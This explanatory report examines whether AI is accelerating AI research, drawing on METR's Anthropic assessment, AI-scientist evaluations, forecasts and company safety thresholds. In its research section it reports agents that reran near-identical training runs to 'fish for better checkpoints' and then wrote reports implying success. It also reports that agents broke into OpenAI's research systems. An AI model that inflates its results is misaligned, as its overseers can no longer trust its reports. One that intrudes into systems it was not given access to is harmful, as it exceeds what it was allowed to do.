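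Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, though AI was automating some components of the work with people still involved. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that AI writes more than 75% of the laboratory's production code. It also reports that the share of code changes with roughly 75% AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but that around 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. Google DeepMind may therefore resemble the invented company above, in which AI writes nearly all the code but research goes only a little faster.

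Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities. This seems to contradict the safety report, though both could be true. The News International describes the approach as AI helping scientists to design, train, debug and enhance its successors, which is much less than AI doing the research itself. New improvements may also be getting harder to find, in which case AI's help could be keeping progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed.

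Some of the help may also have come after the period covered by the safety report's data. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but a company can release models more often by dividing the same improvement into smaller steps. The two statements also had different purposes. The head of a laboratory has a commercial reason to describe its progress as impressive in an interview. Announcing in a safety report that AI research is accelerating would be awkward, because people would then expect stronger safeguards.

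For its assessment in the autumn, Anthropic gave METR access to company data on training and computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR estimated that progress since October 2025 had been roughly twice as fast as in the 19 months before. Mowshowitz gives an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to three times the earlier rate.

The public results are based largely on an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. Including Anthropic's internal models makes it much harder to argue that the company's progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old speed. Someone who looked only at public models could make that argument.

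If progress has doubled and AI accounts for just over half of the increase, which would fit METR's view of the cause, AI alone has made research about 1.5 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, AI must then have sped up at least a third of the work, and considerably more if that work still takes some time. At the bottom of METR's range, AI's own contribution could be as little as a 1.15-times speedup, which many earlier software tools could probably match. AI's contribution is difficult to separate from those of new staff and larger computers, and any change in the trend becomes visible only after the research has produced a better model.

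Readers can't check the strongest evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR adds that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. METR's conclusion still deserves more weight than a company's own estimate, partly because, according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

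The difference between Google DeepMind and Anthropic may be real. Anthropic may have better internal models, or its researchers may have reorganised their work around them sooner. But the difference could also come from the method, because different people made the two assessments and used different measures. METR could settle much of this by doing the same assessment at Google DeepMind.

### Research from start to finish

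Company-wide figures combine thousands of tasks, most of which are parts of larger projects. A few studies have tested whether AI can carry out a whole project in machine learning, where an agent can run its experiments on a computer.

Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes a test of the AI Scientist program, published in Nature in March 2026. The program's first version relied on human-written code templates, while the second starts from a broad research direction and writes its own experiments. In 2025 its developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers knew that AI had written some submissions but not which ones. One paper received an average score of 6.33, above the workshop's acceptance threshold and among the top 45% of submissions. The other two scored below the threshold. The developers then withdrew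 all three, as planned, because they did not want to set a precedent before researchers had agreed on rules for such papers.

The top-scoring paper is weaker evidence of autonomy than a paper produced without human help would be. The program can run on its own, but for this test people chose the most promising work at each major stage. None of the papers came close to meeting the main conference's standard for acceptance, which is higher than a workshop's. The program's common failures include underdeveloped ideas, incorrect code and references to papers that don't exist.

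The developers needed far more reviews than people could write to compare newer models with older ones, so they built an automated reviewer. It predicted ICLR's decisions with 69% accuracy, adjusted so that guessing would score 50%. This is close to the 66% agreement between human reviewers in a comparable study. The automated reviewer gave much higher scores to papers by newer models and by models that could run more experiments, though it might also reward a paper for looking like good research.

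Epoch AI avoided this problem by measuring whether an agent's idea worked. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, which tests whether agents can match a recent advance without having seen it. The advance was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training method in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had to invent a training technique that did better than a strong existing one, each with 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access.

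Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO's gains. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of them, but its method made training much slower. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the slowdown and excluding gains that didn't come from the method. Sol seems to have achieved this by copying methods it already knew. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement.

Both agents had nevertheless written reports that implied success. They had repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best results, and Fable 5 described the reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Because results vary randomly between runs, this can easily look like progress. If identical runs typically differ from their average by one point, the best of ten will beat that average by about 1.5 points, even though nothing has improved. People had to check every claim, which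 uses up some of the time that an automated researcher is supposed to save.

Newer agents had an advantage because their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original paper's results, so thinking of the idea was only part of the difficulty.

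The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because a published advance is a project that worked, and it leaves out the researchers who tried something else and failed. A typical human researcher with the same 3,000 hours might not match SDPO either. The evaluation also covers only one advance so far, and Owen and Bye say recent models did far better than models would have done a year earlier. Still, the results agree with those of Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, whose agents could do the engineering for two unpublished papers but could not produce research that the papers' authors would accept.

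AI agents have done better on narrower problems. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026) describes agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

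People had already identified each failure and how to measure it, so the agents could try a method and see whether the number went down. But a clear measure isn't enough, since the InnovationEval agents also had a score to aim for. Those agents had to improve on a technique that was already strong, which leaves less room for easy gains. The alignment result is good evidence that AI can speed up research once people have defined the problem well. It is weaker evidence that AI can speed up work on failures nobody has learned to measure, which may be more dangerous.

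### Judging which ideas are worth trying

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

Even 60% may overstate the models' ability. Someone who guessed on all 92 pairs would get 46 right on average, and between 37 and 55 right about 95% of the time. The best model got about 55 right, which is at the top of that range. It was also the best of several models, and the highest of several scores tends to be partly due to luck. People got 77% right, or about 71 pairs, which is well above the range expected from guessing.

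Newer models have not clearly improved. Sarah Wang reran the test in November and found that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, 2026). During the same months, AI proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, so skill at solving problems evidently doesn't automatically bring skill at choosing them. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimization tasks, where the problem is already chosen.

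The test has its own weakness, which is that it treats experts' opinions about proposals as the right answers. Experts disagree with one another, and a model with better judgement than theirs would lose marks for it. A stronger version would score answers by which proposals worked once researchers had carried them out.

Poor judgement also matters less when trying an idea is cheap. Suppose one idea in 20 works for an agent and one in five for a good researcher. If each trial costs $1,000, the agent spends $20,000 per success and the researcher $5,000, and a company might pay the extra $15,000 to get results sooner. If each trial is a large training run costing $1 million, the agent spends $20 million per success and the researcher $5 million. Companies therefore have good reason to use agents for small experiments first and keep people in charge of the large ones, which is roughly the division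 of labour OpenAI describes.

### When feedback speeds up and when it fades

If METR is right that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled, it could keep rising, stay at the new level or fall again. The outcome depends largely on how quickly improvements become harder to find.

Forecasters can express this as a number, *r*, which is how many times AI software doubles in efficiency each time the total research effort behind it doubles. Software that is twice as efficient needs half the computing power to do the same work.

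The simplest case is one in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Each time the software doubles in efficiency, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. But the next doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the last one. With twice as many researchers to supply that effort, it takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three go like this:

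| Value of *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |

Feedback accelerates progress if *r* is above 1. If *r* equals 1, progress continues at a steady exponential rate, and if it is below 1, progress slows even as the number of AI researchers grows. Without feedback, progress would slow in all three cases. For example, a company with a fixed number of human researchers and *r* equal to 2 would need about 17 months for its second doubling and 24 for its third.

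While people still do part of the work, the feedback is weaker than the table suggests. If AI does 80% of the research, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to five times, however many AI researchers the company can run. Once research gets close to that limit, better AI adds almost nothing, and the growing difficulty of finding improvements slows progress down again. Research can keep accelerating only if AI takes over more of the remaining 20%. Taking over half of it would raise the limit to ten times. A change in the small share of planning done by OpenAI's agents would therefore be more informative than a rise from 3.1 agent-workdays to six.

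The evidence on *r* somewhat favours feedback being strong enough, but it isn't conclusive. If feedback is as strong as Eth and Davidson think it could be, the first systems able to fully automate AI development might produce dramatically more advanced ones within months, even with no new computers. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or diminishing returns at Anthropic strong enough to prevent further acceleration, though the company removed the analysis of individual bottlenecks from the public version. That finding covers about a year in which people were still doing much of the research, so it doesn't show what would happen after they stopped.

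Small errors in *r* matter a great deal but would be hard to detect early. If *r* is 1.1, each doubling takes about 6% less time than the one before, whereas if it is 0.9, each takes about 8% more. Efficiency measurements are too rough to distinguish these reliably after one or two doublings. After ten further doublings, however, a doubling would take about half as long as the first if *r* is 1.1 and more than twice as long if it is 0.9.

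### The role of computing power

The table is based on the assumption that research needs only researchers, but researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Eth and Davidson identify two ways this could slow a company that had fully automated its research. A fixed amount of computing power limits how many experiments the company can run at once, and training each new generation of models could take months.

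The second limit caps the overall speedup, as any slow step does. Suppose a company takes nine months to develop a new generation and three months to train it. If AI did the development instantly, a new generation would still take three months, which is only four times as fast.

Eth and Davidson expect both limits to slow progress but think companies could find ways around them. Better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so the same computers could run more experiments and finish training sooner. This works best if small experiments predict well what will happen in large models. If researchers have to test each idea at full size, and use every gain in efficiency to train something bigger, experiments won't need any less computing power and the extra AI researchers will have to wait for computers.

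An episode at OpenAI suggests that computing power is already scarce. On 7 August, the company restricted experiments on its Astra models after early evidence that they might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the processors allocated to Astra-class work in the training runs that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. Use by other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. Researchers could hardly have found uses for so many processors in a week unless they already had other experiments waiting, though some of these may have been less valuable than the ones they replaced.

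Growth in computing power also makes past speed-ups harder to interpret. OpenAI ran more experiments per person while it was adding computers, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure this year. If investment slowed, it might become clear that some of the recent progress came from the new computers rather than from AI.

Safety could become another limit. In July, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after agents broke into the company's research systems. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects progress to be "increasingly" limited by how much companies trust their monitoring, according to Kahn. Amdahl's law applies here too. If people have to review each new model for a month before anyone uses it for research, faster agents won't shorten the review.

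Companies could test whether researchers' time or computing power limits progress more. For three months, one group of research teams could have twice its usual number of AI agents but the same computing power, while a second group had twice its usual computing power for experiments but the same number of agents. If the first group found more improvements, researchers' time would be the tighter limit, and adding AI researchers would speed up research. If the second group found more, computing power would be the tighter limit, and most of the first group's extra agents would have been waiting for a processor.

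## What the discovery milestone does to timelines

A discovery improves a forecast only if forecasters learn something from it that existing trends had not shown. The past year allows a partial check, because several forecasters wrote down in advance what AI would discover by the end of 2026, or how fast it would improve.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

OpenAI's forecast that AI would be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 was much too cautious about mathematics. Ten months after making it, the company used its own models to settle a Millennium Prize problem. The forecast wasn't strictly wrong, because OpenAI hadn't ruled out more significant discoveries before 2028, but a mathematics department that planned around that date would have been unprepared. The forecast fits biology in 2026 fairly well, since nobody yet knows what Anthropic's enzyme system does.

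People at OpenAI seem to have been surprised too. Noam Brown, a researcher there, says in an interview about the result, "We never want to be in a situation again where we underestimate the AI" (Patel, *Noam Brown*, 2026).

In a podcast looking ahead to 2040, Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI discussed whether AI would solve the Riemann hypothesis within five years. AI solved it years before that deadline. Expectations about what happens after a proof can go out of date just as fast. Six days after Alpöge announced his proof, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic had used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000, so mathematicians may absorb it sooner than its original length suggested.

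Cotra's January trend forecast has held up better than Cotra feared in March. Its median for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. By 5 March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the forecast already felt much too conservative. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to the January median, though the comparison is loose because METR has since added harder tasks. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so Cotra may have given up on the forecast too soon.

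The AI Futures Project, a research group, has both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. Its 2025 scenario, AI 2027, described AI companies going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The group's newer model then proved too slow. In August 2026, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November. Lifland and colleagues now infer a 1.7-fold speed-up from METR's assessment of Anthropic, and this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the original scenario.

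### When the question is the problem

These errors were about timing, so they give forecasters reason to change their estimates of how fast AI is improving, whereas an error in defining the milestone is only a reason to rewrite the question.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, predicted in 2025 that agents would make a meaningful scientific discovery from hypothesis to paper within a year. The report's *AI predictions for 2027* grades that prediction "Partial". Edison Scientific, Zhejiang University's Qiushi Engine and Google's Co-Scientist had all reported discoveries, but scientists did not broadly agree that the results were significant. Another year might not settle the matter, because the prediction included no way to measure significance.

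The report had defined autonomy more carefully. The State of AI Report's *Can AI Agents Make Scientific Discoveries?* allowed people to choose the broad field and provide physical access, but not to supply the central idea. AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication result fell just short because people chose the problem, wrote the program that scored the attempts and decided that the result mattered. The autumn's famous proofs would also fall short by this standard, since people had posed all the problems and staff chose which ones to attempt. A forecaster could have predicted the proofs exactly and still been unsure how to answer.

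The report has graded 69 of its predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. Five of the ten it graded in 2026 were partials. Some of these involved events that had not finished, such as an election, while others depended on how to interpret words like "meaningful" and "major".

OpenAI's automated research intern is an even clearer case. In October, a month after OpenAI announced it, the forecasting company FutureSearch gave only a 43% chance that the announcement satisfied FutureSearch's own forecasting question. Most of the doubt was about whether the system was "autonomous" in the sense the question required, which better predictions of AI progress would not resolve.

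| Forecast | What had happened by early December 2026 | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: very small discoveries in 2026 | Major results in mathematics, small and disputed ones in biology | Timing, in one field |
| State of AI Report: an end-to-end discovery within a year | Several candidates, with no agreement on their significance | Definition |
| OpenAI: a research intern by September 2026 | The company said it had succeeded | Definition |
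| Cotra: a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026 | Up to 27 hours, on a changed set of tasks | Little error so far |
| AI 2027: the pace of progress in 2025 | About 65–75% of the predicted pace | Timing, too early |
| AI Futures Model: less than 4% for a speed-up of 1.7 times by November | An estimated speed-up of 1.7 times | Timing, too late |

Six forecasts are too few to rank the methods, and they were not chosen at random. But the two forecasts that had problems with definitions were both about research milestones, while the forecasts of measured quantities could be scored as right or wrong. Forecasters of discoveries can expect to spend much of their effort on wording the question.

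### Whether AI models can foresee discoveries

Forecasters could hand some of this work to AI models, which are trained on far more science than any person has read. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. They turned 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026, across eight disciplines, into questions for six models. The main results cover advances that came after each model's training data ended.

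In one advance, researchers identified compounds that strengthened the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening fentanyl's effects on breathing and the heart. The result came in December 2025. GPT-5.4 predicted that nobody would show this by then, estimated that the result would come in November 2029, and picked the wrong mechanism from a list of four.

The test, called CUSP, has four kinds of question:

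- **Whether an advance will happen.** The models were right between 45% and 53% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and always answering "no" would score 57%.
- **Which method will achieve it.** GPT-5.4 chose the right method from four options 79% of the time, against 25% for guessing.
- **How to achieve it, with no options given.** GPT-5.4 did best, with 5 out of 10. Its proposals were often workable but seldom resembled what scientists went on to do.
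- **When it will happen.** Every model's typical guess was too late. The median error was four months for Llama 3.3, six and a half for GPT-5.4 and 26 for GPT-4o.

The models could often identify how a discovery might be made, but this did little to help them predict whether or when someone would make it.

However, the near-chance scores may come less from poor foresight than from the fine detail of the questions, some of which differ from a true claim by only a small change. GPT-5.4 did no better than chance on whether advances would happen, even when scientists had already made them before its training data ended.

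The late dates are also hard to interpret because CUSP asks about advances that did happen by March 2026. Suppose a forecaster correctly thinks that each of 100 advances is equally likely to come at any time in the next four years, and so guesses two years for all of them. About 25 will arrive in the first year, after six months on average. On a test that included only those 25, the forecaster's guesses would be 18 months too late on average. Wu and colleagues also wrote some questions before anyone knew the answers, which avoids this problem. On one of these, every model still predicted too late a date for AI to score 83% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of using computers, but this is a single example.

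When people and GPT-4o had the same evidence about 100 advances in AI, people were right about whether an advance would happen 73% of the time, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was one of the oldest models in the study, and the people took part after many of the advances had happened. They skipped any they recognised, but may still have known roughly how far the field had moved.

Wu and colleagues score each date by the formula e^(−0.1*m*), where *m* is the error in months, so a perfect guess scores 1 and a guess that is off by ten months scores 0.37. The models averaged 0.48 for advances in AI and 0.20 for chemistry, equivalent to constant errors of about seven and 16 months respectively. An AI-generated date for a discovery in chemistry should therefore have a much wider margin of error than one for a new AI method. All six models are now old, and the newest systems may do better.

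### Extrapolating the time horizon

Trend forecasting avoids having to imagine particular discoveries. If horizons keep growing from 27 hours at the rate that Kinniment and colleagues estimate, the number of months until they reach *H* hours is:

3.6 × log₂(*H*/27)

A working month (about 167 hours) is 2.6 doublings away, and a working year (2,000 hours) is 6.2. The table also shows the effect of slower doubling. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives Lifland's median estimate of the doubling time as 4.5 months. The doubling time from 2019 to 2025 was roughly seven months.

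| Doubling time | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 9 months away, around September 2027 | 22 months away, around October 2028 |
| 4.5 months | 12 months away, around November 2027 | 28 months away, around March 2029 |
| 7 months | 18 months away, around June 2028 | 43 months away, around July 2030 |

Expected timelines have shortened quickly. METR (2025) wrote in August that agents might match human researchers on challenging months-long projects in under a decade if recent trends held. At the latest rate of growth, agents' time horizon on software tasks would reach three working months in early 2028. But an agent that can finish a three-month software task may not be able to run a three-month research project.

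Measurement error has a fairly small effect on these dates. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 long tasks and had to estimate the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A horizon of 27 hours could really be as low as 12 hours or as high as 62, which would shift every date in the first row by only about four months. It remains untested whether METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the true trend would be steeper.

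The kind of task being measured is a bigger worry. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) points out that forecasters extrapolate what is easy to measure, which isn't the same as how close AI is to doing AI research. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test scores it.

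Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. He finds that, for comparable models and an 80% chance of success, estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart would predict. If he is right, AI will reach a working month of real research much later than September 2027.

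Naam's comparison has weaknesses, some of which he discusses. Some real tasks are impossible or badly specified, and they count against a model. If no one can do 15% of the tasks that staff hand over, a model must succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Staff also tend to give better models harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, the company where METR found the strongest evidence of acceleration. Still, his figures fit OpenAI's finding that people often had to step in during tasks of four to eight hours.

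Forecasters also disagree about which horizon would matter. The AI Futures Project uses the trend to date an "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, Kokotajlo's median for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he had lowered the horizon he thought it required, measured at 80% success, from three years to one. At his estimated doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, and they had added other forecasting methods.

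Their preferred replacement is coding uplift, or how much faster engineers work with AI. They assume that the uplift minus one keeps doubling at a steady rate. For example, if engineers work 1.5 times as fast and the extra 0.5 doubles every six months, it will reach 8 after two years, and engineers will work nine times as fast. Coding uplift is closer to what forecasters care about, but measuring it depends on engineers judging their own speed correctly.

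The trend would flatten if companies added computers more slowly, and steepen if AI's help with AI research more than made up for the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

### What a discovery adds to the trend

A model with a 27-hour horizon might solve a problem that has defeated mathematicians for decades, because models sometimes succeed at tasks well beyond their horizon and a discovery needs only one success.

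METR's method assumes that the chance of success falls gradually as tasks get longer. Suppose, for illustration, that a model with a 27-hour horizon has an 80% chance on tasks a fifth as long. Its chance on a task of *T* hours is then about:

1 / (1 + (*T*/27)^0.86)

For a task that would take a skilled person a working year, this gives a 2.4% chance of success. A company that made 100 independent attempts would have a 91% chance of at least one success, which a proof checker would identify. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes, and nobody knows how long a skilled person would have needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Even so, the trend makes OpenAI's October collection less surprising than it looks. Its models fully solved about 6% of the problems they tried.

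How much a discovery should change a forecast depends on how much more likely it was under one view than under another. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated by 2029. The percentages in this example are invented.

| Event by the end of 2026 | Chance if automation is coming by 2029 | Chance if it isn't | Forecaster's new probability of automation by 2029 |
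|---|---|---|---|
| AI proves a famous theorem | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| AI makes a major biological discovery through ten rounds of experiments | 20% | 2% | 91% |

Someone who already thought mathematics was a special case, because computers can check proofs, would learn little from the first event. The second, which hasn't happened, would be much stronger evidence because it would show skill where feedback is slow and ambiguous. METR's tasks provide little evidence about that kind of skill.

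Discoveries have one clear advantage over the trend in that their meaning doesn't change. METR has to replace its tasks as models master them, so a 27-hour horizon in November 2026 isn't quite the same quantity as a five-hour horizon in January. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have meant the same thing in any year. Famous results are therefore useful for checking a trend, though they are too rare and irregular to replace it.

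### Why current forecasts differ

In November the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates much earlier. Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish forecaster, had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Now every forecaster who contributed to Lifland and colleagues' update expects one in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down substantially. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

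The largest single reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the doubling in speed there, which is where the figure of 1.7 comes from (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive:

- Extending the recent improvement in research taste, or skill at choosing what to try, gives July or September 2027.
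- Extending the share of tasks automated at Anthropic gives late 2027.
- Extending the speed-ups that staff report gives mid-2028.
- Running the AI Futures Model many times and keeping only the simulated futures that match the 1.7 figure gives a median of February 2027.

None of these methods uses a scientific discovery as an input, although the group published them two months after the Navier–Stokes proof. Patel, by contrast, shortened his timelines partly because of mathematics.

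The February date deserves the least confidence because fewer than 4% of the model's simulated futures matched what happened, and those may have matched for the wrong reasons. In the typical matching future, AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, which is hard to reconcile with new models' near-chance scores on the TASTE test of research proposals. The figure of 1.7 is also uncertain. METR says that its researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to interpret the evidence behind it.

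Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median of 2040 for full automation. The AI Futures Project's date is 13 years earlier, partly because it is for automating AI research at one company, which is much less than automating the whole economy. Erdil and Kokotajlo are closer on whether AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029, and according to Patel, they agreed that their probabilities weren't hugely different.

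In the 2023 discussion *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo's median estimate for when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs was four years away, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40. That put Kokotajlo's median in 2027, the year he still favours, and Erdil's in the 2060s. In 2025 the Dwarkesh Podcast summarised Erdil's view as AGI being three decades away. The milestones aren't identical, but Erdil has moved a long way towards Kokotajlo.

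Their remaining disagreement is mostly about bottlenecks. Erdil says the main question is whether AI could keep improving itself by many orders of magnitude with a fixed stock of computers and roughly fixed data from the outside world. He puts the chance of this in the next three years at 10–20%. FutureSearch, which contributed to AI 2027's forecasts, also expected the scenario's events much later than AI 2027's main authors did, because AI research depends on real-world experiments. In October, it estimated a 31% chance that Google DeepMind will report reaching one of its thresholds for automated AI research by the end of 2027. This is partly a forecast about disclosure, since a company can reach such a threshold without reporting it promptly.

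Some of the disagreement is also about whether skills transfer between fields. Kokotajlo expects today's weaknesses, such as needing far more data than a person to learn a skill, to disappear relatively quickly once AI research is automated. In METR's newest tests, according to Newsroom America, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, even as their time horizons on checkable tasks kept growing. This is some evidence against automatic transfer in current models, but Kokotajlo's claim is about what much better systems could learn, and nobody can test those yet.

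| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert | More than 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
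| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| FutureSearch | Google DeepMind reports reaching a threshold for automated AI research | About 31% by the end of 2027 |

One of the State of AI Report's new predictions would help to separate these views. The prediction is that an autonomous AI team, setting its own agenda, will beat human-led research on AI models with equal time and computing power. Equal computing power would rule out the explanation that the AI won because it had more processors, and setting an agenda would test whether the AI has the judgement that current models seem to lack. The report will grade the prediction in 2027. If no AI team has won by then, the AI Futures Project's forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher that year will probably have only a few months left to come true.

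## Rules and commitments made before the threshold is reached

Forecasters who disagree by a decade about when AI will reach a given level can still agree on what a company should do when it does. They have to agree early because most safeguards take months to build. The third test of a threshold is whether reaching it calls for different action, and a rule written in advance has to specify that action.

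### The parts of a trigger

A trigger is a rule that ties an action to a capability. A town on a river might use a similar rule for floods, agreeing to evacuate when a gauge upstream reads four metres. The rule has a defined level, a measurement and a required response. It gives enough lead time if the water takes longer to arrive than people take to leave. A gauge in the town square would measure the danger more accurately, but it would show the flood too late for people to evacuate.

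For AI, the lead time depends on how fast models improve. Suppose a capability doubles every *D* months, and a company needs *T* months to test a model and prepare its safeguards. The trigger then has to be no higher than this fraction of the dangerous level:

2^(−*T*/*D*)

Time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. If preparation takes six months, a company would have to act when its models reached 31% of the horizon it feared. If automated research cut the doubling time to 1.8 months, the company would have to act at 10% of that horizon. Faster AI research would therefore make every other trigger too late unless someone lowered it.

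Setting a trigger too early deprives biologists of a useful tool and makes companies use computing power on monitoring before the danger has arrived. After a few false alarms, everyone has a reason to weaken the rule. A trigger set too late may be useless, since nobody can recall a published recipe for a pathogen or a model that thieves have copied.

The right balance depends on the cost of the response. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion. Spending $50 million to vet the users of a biology model is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 0.05 percentage points. A $5 billion pause in development has to lower it by more than five points. Cheaper responses should therefore have earlier triggers that require less evidence.

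### Company thresholds for automated AI research

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each field it tracks. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach. Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework, and Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy.

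The table lists the levels for AI research in version 2 of OpenAI's framework, Google DeepMind's September 2025 text, and version 3 of Anthropic's policy (February 2026).

| Company and level | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | Fully automated AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Stop further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
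| Google DeepMind, acceleration | The use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Stronger security and a review of the case that the model is safe |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Stronger security still, and the same kind of review |
| Anthropic | AI can fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams in fields that affect international security, including AI | A published assessment of the risks and safeguards |

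The companies have disagreed about how much acceleration is dangerous. OpenAI's Critical level requires progress to be five times as fast as in 2024. Anthropic's 2025 policy put its highest level for AI research at two years of progress in one year, measured against the average pace from 2018 to 2024. Google DeepMind gives no number. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, which would be near Anthropic's highest level but well below OpenAI's Critical level, though METR compared it with a more recent period.

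OpenAI's fivefold measure would also provide a late warning. The framework's example is a generation of progress, such as the step from o1 to o3, in four weeks. If "several months" means three, the company would have completed about three generations before the evidence was complete. OpenAI labels this a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, the superhuman research agent. But *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a May 2026 critique, points out that OpenAI hasn't defined how such an agent would differ from today's systems, which are already superhuman at some narrow tasks.

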